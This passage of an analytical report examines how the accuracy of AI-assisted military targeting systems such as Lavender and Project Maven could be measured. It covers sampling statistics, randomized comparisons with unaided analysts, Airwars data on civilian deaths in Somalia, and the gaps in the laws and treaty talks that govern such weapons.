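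Unacknowledged widening is harder to challenge because it may consist of many small judgements, such as an engineer's choice of training examples or an analyst's reading of "affiliate". The people making them need not believe they are making policy. In the invented example, an open decision would require someone to sign an order making targets of the 7,000 policemen, ministry staff and rescue workers on the list. If reviewers instead began to mark such people as correct identifications, the army could kill the same 7,000 and report that its precision had risen to 95%.

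## What an evaluation would have to measure

An outside evaluator could learn little from that 95% figure without knowing how the reviewers defined "militant" and when they adopted that definition. An error rate for a targeting system needs a written, dated definition of the target, precise enough that two people reading the same file would usually reach the same answer. "Has a lasting combat role in the military wing on the day of the check" might be precise enough, but "affiliated with the group" would not.

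Checkers also have to record the facts behind each verdict, such as "traffic policeman, no known combat role", so that an evaluator can rescore the name under a different definition. Whenever the army changed its rule, the evaluator could then publish the results under both the old and new rules, like the 76% and 95% in the invented example.

The checkers should not be the people who chose the targets, and they need evidence that the software has not used. Suppose 80% of the names on a list are members, and the checkers confirm 99% of the members but also half of the non-members, because they are reading the same call records as the software. They would report a precision of 89% instead of 80%. Checking 30,000 names instead of 300 would reduce the margin of error but would not correct this overestimate.

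Having two teams label the same names separately would reveal some labelling errors. If they disagree about 15% of the names, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 7.5%, and neither team's labels could verify a claim of 99% precision. Agreement is less informative, since both teams may have made the same mistake.

### How many names to check

When checkers draw names at random, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is about

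1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of names they find correct and n is the number they check. For 300 names at 90%, that is 3.4 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many names.

The formula fails when the checkers find no mistakes, because it then gives a margin of error of zero. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n correct names in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3 ÷ n. An error rate of up to about 3 ÷ n is therefore plausible after n checks without a mistake.

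| Names checked | Margin of error if 90% are correct | Highest plausible error rate if all are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 points | 3% |
| 300 | 3.4 points | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 1.1 points | 0.1% |

The number of strikes limits what their record could prove about "near certainty". American officials counted 473 strikes outside the main war zones between 2009 and 2015. Even if investigators had cleared every one, they could have concluded only that the error rate was probably below 0.6%. About 60 strikes without an error would be enough to show 95% certainty.

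An evaluation would have to sample the names near the threshold separately. If an evaluator draws 300 names at random from a list of 30,000, only about ten will come from the last 1,000 that officers added. If six of those ten are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 26% to 88%. A separate sample of about 300 from the last 1,000 reduces the margin of error to about five percentage points either way.

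Thirty analysts could check 300 names in ten days if each name took one analyst a full day, although an army at war may object that it can't spare them. The army would have to postpone strikes on those 300 people in the meantime, and some of the members among them would escape. That loss would be small for an army that plans to strike thousands.

### The people nobody flags

Checking flagged names can't show how many members the system missed. The first invented screening system found 900 members and left 100 among 989,110 unflagged people, or about one in 9,900. An evaluator would have to investigate about 10,000 of these people at random, whom nobody suspected, to expect to find one member. If he found none, nearly 300 could still be there, and the miss rate could be as high as 25%.

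An army could estimate a system's coverage with less work by checking it against a second list from an independent source. In Gaza, the army could take the fighters named in documents it captured during the war and count how many Lavender had already marked. That share would be a fair estimate of Lavender's coverage if engineers had not trained the system on the same documents and if the documents named junior fighters as well as commanders. Without such a list, an army mostly learns about the members its system missed when they attack, and members who attack may not resemble those who don't.

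Statisticians call the general difficulty the "selective labels problem", in which a decision determines whose true status anyone later learns. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied it in American bail hearings. A judge can release an arrested person on a promise to return, or demand a cash deposit. If the judge demands cash, nobody finds out what the person would have done if released on a promise alone.

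### Would people do better alone?

The best argument for targeting software is that if it prevents some human mistakes, an army that refuses to use it is choosing to kill more innocent people. This argument does not require the software to be very accurate, because people without it also kill the wrong man. American forces did so in Takhar, and an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm attributed the vast majority to human error.

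The reasoning is valid, but the 2,000 incidents can't establish that people make fewer mistakes with software. People made most of the decisions, so they would have made most of the mistakes however good they were. Testing the claim requires comparing people with and without the software on the same cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues designed such a comparison.

One method uses a random draw to determine whether the human sees the software's recommendation, and the human always makes the final decision. In bail decisions, the court can count the people who broke the law or missed a hearing after judges released them, but not those who had to post cash and would have behaved well if released. The random draw makes the two groups of cases alike, so each contains about the same number of people who would behave well if released. If judges with the software release ten fewer of these people,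 they must have demanded cash from about ten more. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference between the two groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to 1,891 hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the software was a simple risk score based on the arrested person's age and criminal history. Judges disagreed with its recommendation in about 30% of cases when they did not see it and about 25% when they did, so it influenced them a little, but their error rate did not change. For missed hearings and violent crime, following the score alone would have produced more errors than the judges made, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have done neither. A large language model available in 2024 also did worse than the judges, though newer models might not.

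An army could run a similar trial without striking anyone. In an invented example, two groups of analysts each receive 1,000 randomly assigned files. Analysts without software approve 300 names, of which 280 are members. Analysts with software approve 400, of which 360 are members. Investigators check only the approved names, without knowing which group approved them. Nobody knows how many members the files contain, but the two groups received about the same number, so the group with software missed about 80 fewer. It also approved 40 non-members instead of 20. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the software prevented about 60 mistakes overall. If killing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a militant go, the 20 extra wrongful approvals outweigh the 80 extra members found.

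The trial compares judgments about the same files, but screening software also adds names that no analyst would otherwise have looked at. An evaluator would have to compare total deaths as well as error rates. If software halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong person but the army struck ten times as often, the army would kill five times as many people by mistake.

The result also depends on what the unaided analysts are allowed to do. An officer with 20 seconds and a software rating may well outperform an officer with 20 seconds and no rating, but may still do much worse than Israeli analysts did before the war, when they had to cross-check the evidence about each man. A fair trial would give the unaided group the time it would normally take, even if it approved fewer names.

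Experiments on soldiers since 2024 have mostly not measured what an evaluation would need to. The West Point cadets received advice that was randomly right or wrong, so their results show how readily they followed a machine but not whether a machine of realistic accuracy would have helped them.

The best-known error of the Iran war, the attack on a school in Minab, is a reason not to assume that people do better with software than without it. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in a Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI. If they are right, the missiles probably did not just miss the naval base next door. But this is one strike among thousands and the review remains secret, so this case can't establish how the error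 rate with AI compares with the rate without it.

### Project Maven in Somalia

In November 2026 the British monitoring group Airwars published a rough comparison of American strikes before and after the introduction of AI. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses software to detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates its introduction at a Somali airbase to December 2017, based on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's version of the article.

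| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for about 19. The higher rate is uncertain. About nine of the earlier strikes and at least 31 of the later ones reportedly harmed civilians, but with so few strikes, chance alone could explain the difference in the share that did.

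The comparison can't isolate Maven's effect. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty there. His administration also let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have raised the number of strikes, and the looser rules could also have raised deaths per strike. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the numbers, but they also aren't evidence that Maven made targeting less accurate.

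The counts themselves have weaknesses. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries bomb Somalia, so a broad count may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States, while a narrow one may miss US strikes disguised as someone else's. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the data from before 2019. The collector may therefore have changed partway through the later period, which could have affected how many deaths were recorded.

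Bot Mutiny notes that the article contains no response from the Pentagon. Palantir, which makes the software staff use to access Maven, said its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The military's earlier count of civilian casualties in Somalia was far below Airwars'. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged two civilian casualties from hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade, a woman and a child killed near the town of El Buur in April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

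The command first described the El Buur dead as five "terrorists" and said no civilians had died, according to The Intercept (2019). A year later, it acknowledged that two of the dead were civilians. An evaluator who relied on the first statement would have counted both as correct targets.

Official labels can also move much closer to those of outsiders. After Airwars documented the 2025 American bombing of Yemen strike by strike, a Defense Department report accepted that two of the strikes had killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). For Somalia, outsiders now have less official data to compare with their own, because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

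A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same places and months, but the military classifies information about which strikes used it and may not always have that information. In February 2024, American aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior technology official at US Central Command said that Maven had helped find them. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later acknowledged his death as unintended. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was used in that strike, then said the command had "no way of knowing".

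The military could fix this with fairly little effort. According to the same investigation, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, has created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If staff copied that notice into the record of each strike that used such a product, investigators could at least separate those strikes from the rest.

Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the detection accuracy of Maven's first models was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10%. Engineers had trained them on footage from Somalia, so they may have done better there. But even a correct detection can lead to a wrongful strike. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and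 a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm workers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim. If Barakat is right, a test of object detection would still count this as a success, because there was a vehicle on the road.

### What the rules require

The oldest relevant duty is in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states that have joined the Protocol to decide, before they adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. A conscientious reviewer could demand everything an evaluator needs, but the article sets no error rate or testing method and does not require states to publish the result. Lawyers can also argue about whether software that produces a list of names is a "means or method of warfare". A review before adoption also cannot assess a change made afterwards, such as an intelligence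 unit widening the target definition a year later.

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is more specific about testing. It requires realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, new tests after changes to the system, and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The retesting requirement is close to what an evaluator would want, but it applies to changes in the weapon, and the weapon and its code may stay the same when analysts begin to count police officers as militants. Because the directive governs weapon systems, it probably doesn't cover a database that supplies names to analysts either.

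Neither instrument requires anyone to measure errors once strikes have begun. Hudson (2026) argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the United States has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would be useful, but it would apply only after someone had recognised the harm, and an army that records unidentified dead as enemies may not recognise it. The House bill would require a non-AI source for every AI-generated target, but this would not show how often the names were wrong.

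The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects nobody can adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. Under that ban, evaluators would not need to measure an error rate for weapons that target people. The ICRC's reasons are partly ethical, so a very low error rate would not change its position.

In November 2026 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Halfway through the meeting, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States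 preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. The final decision gives a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and leaves open whether it will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

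Even the stronger text would probably not have covered the systems that score people. The UN's working definition of an autonomous weapon is a system that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Bot Mutiny, summarising The Intercept, notes that this excludes target identification software such as Maven, because the same system must both select and strike the target. Lavender would be excluded for the same reason, since by all accounts a person approved each name and a pilot dropped the bomb.
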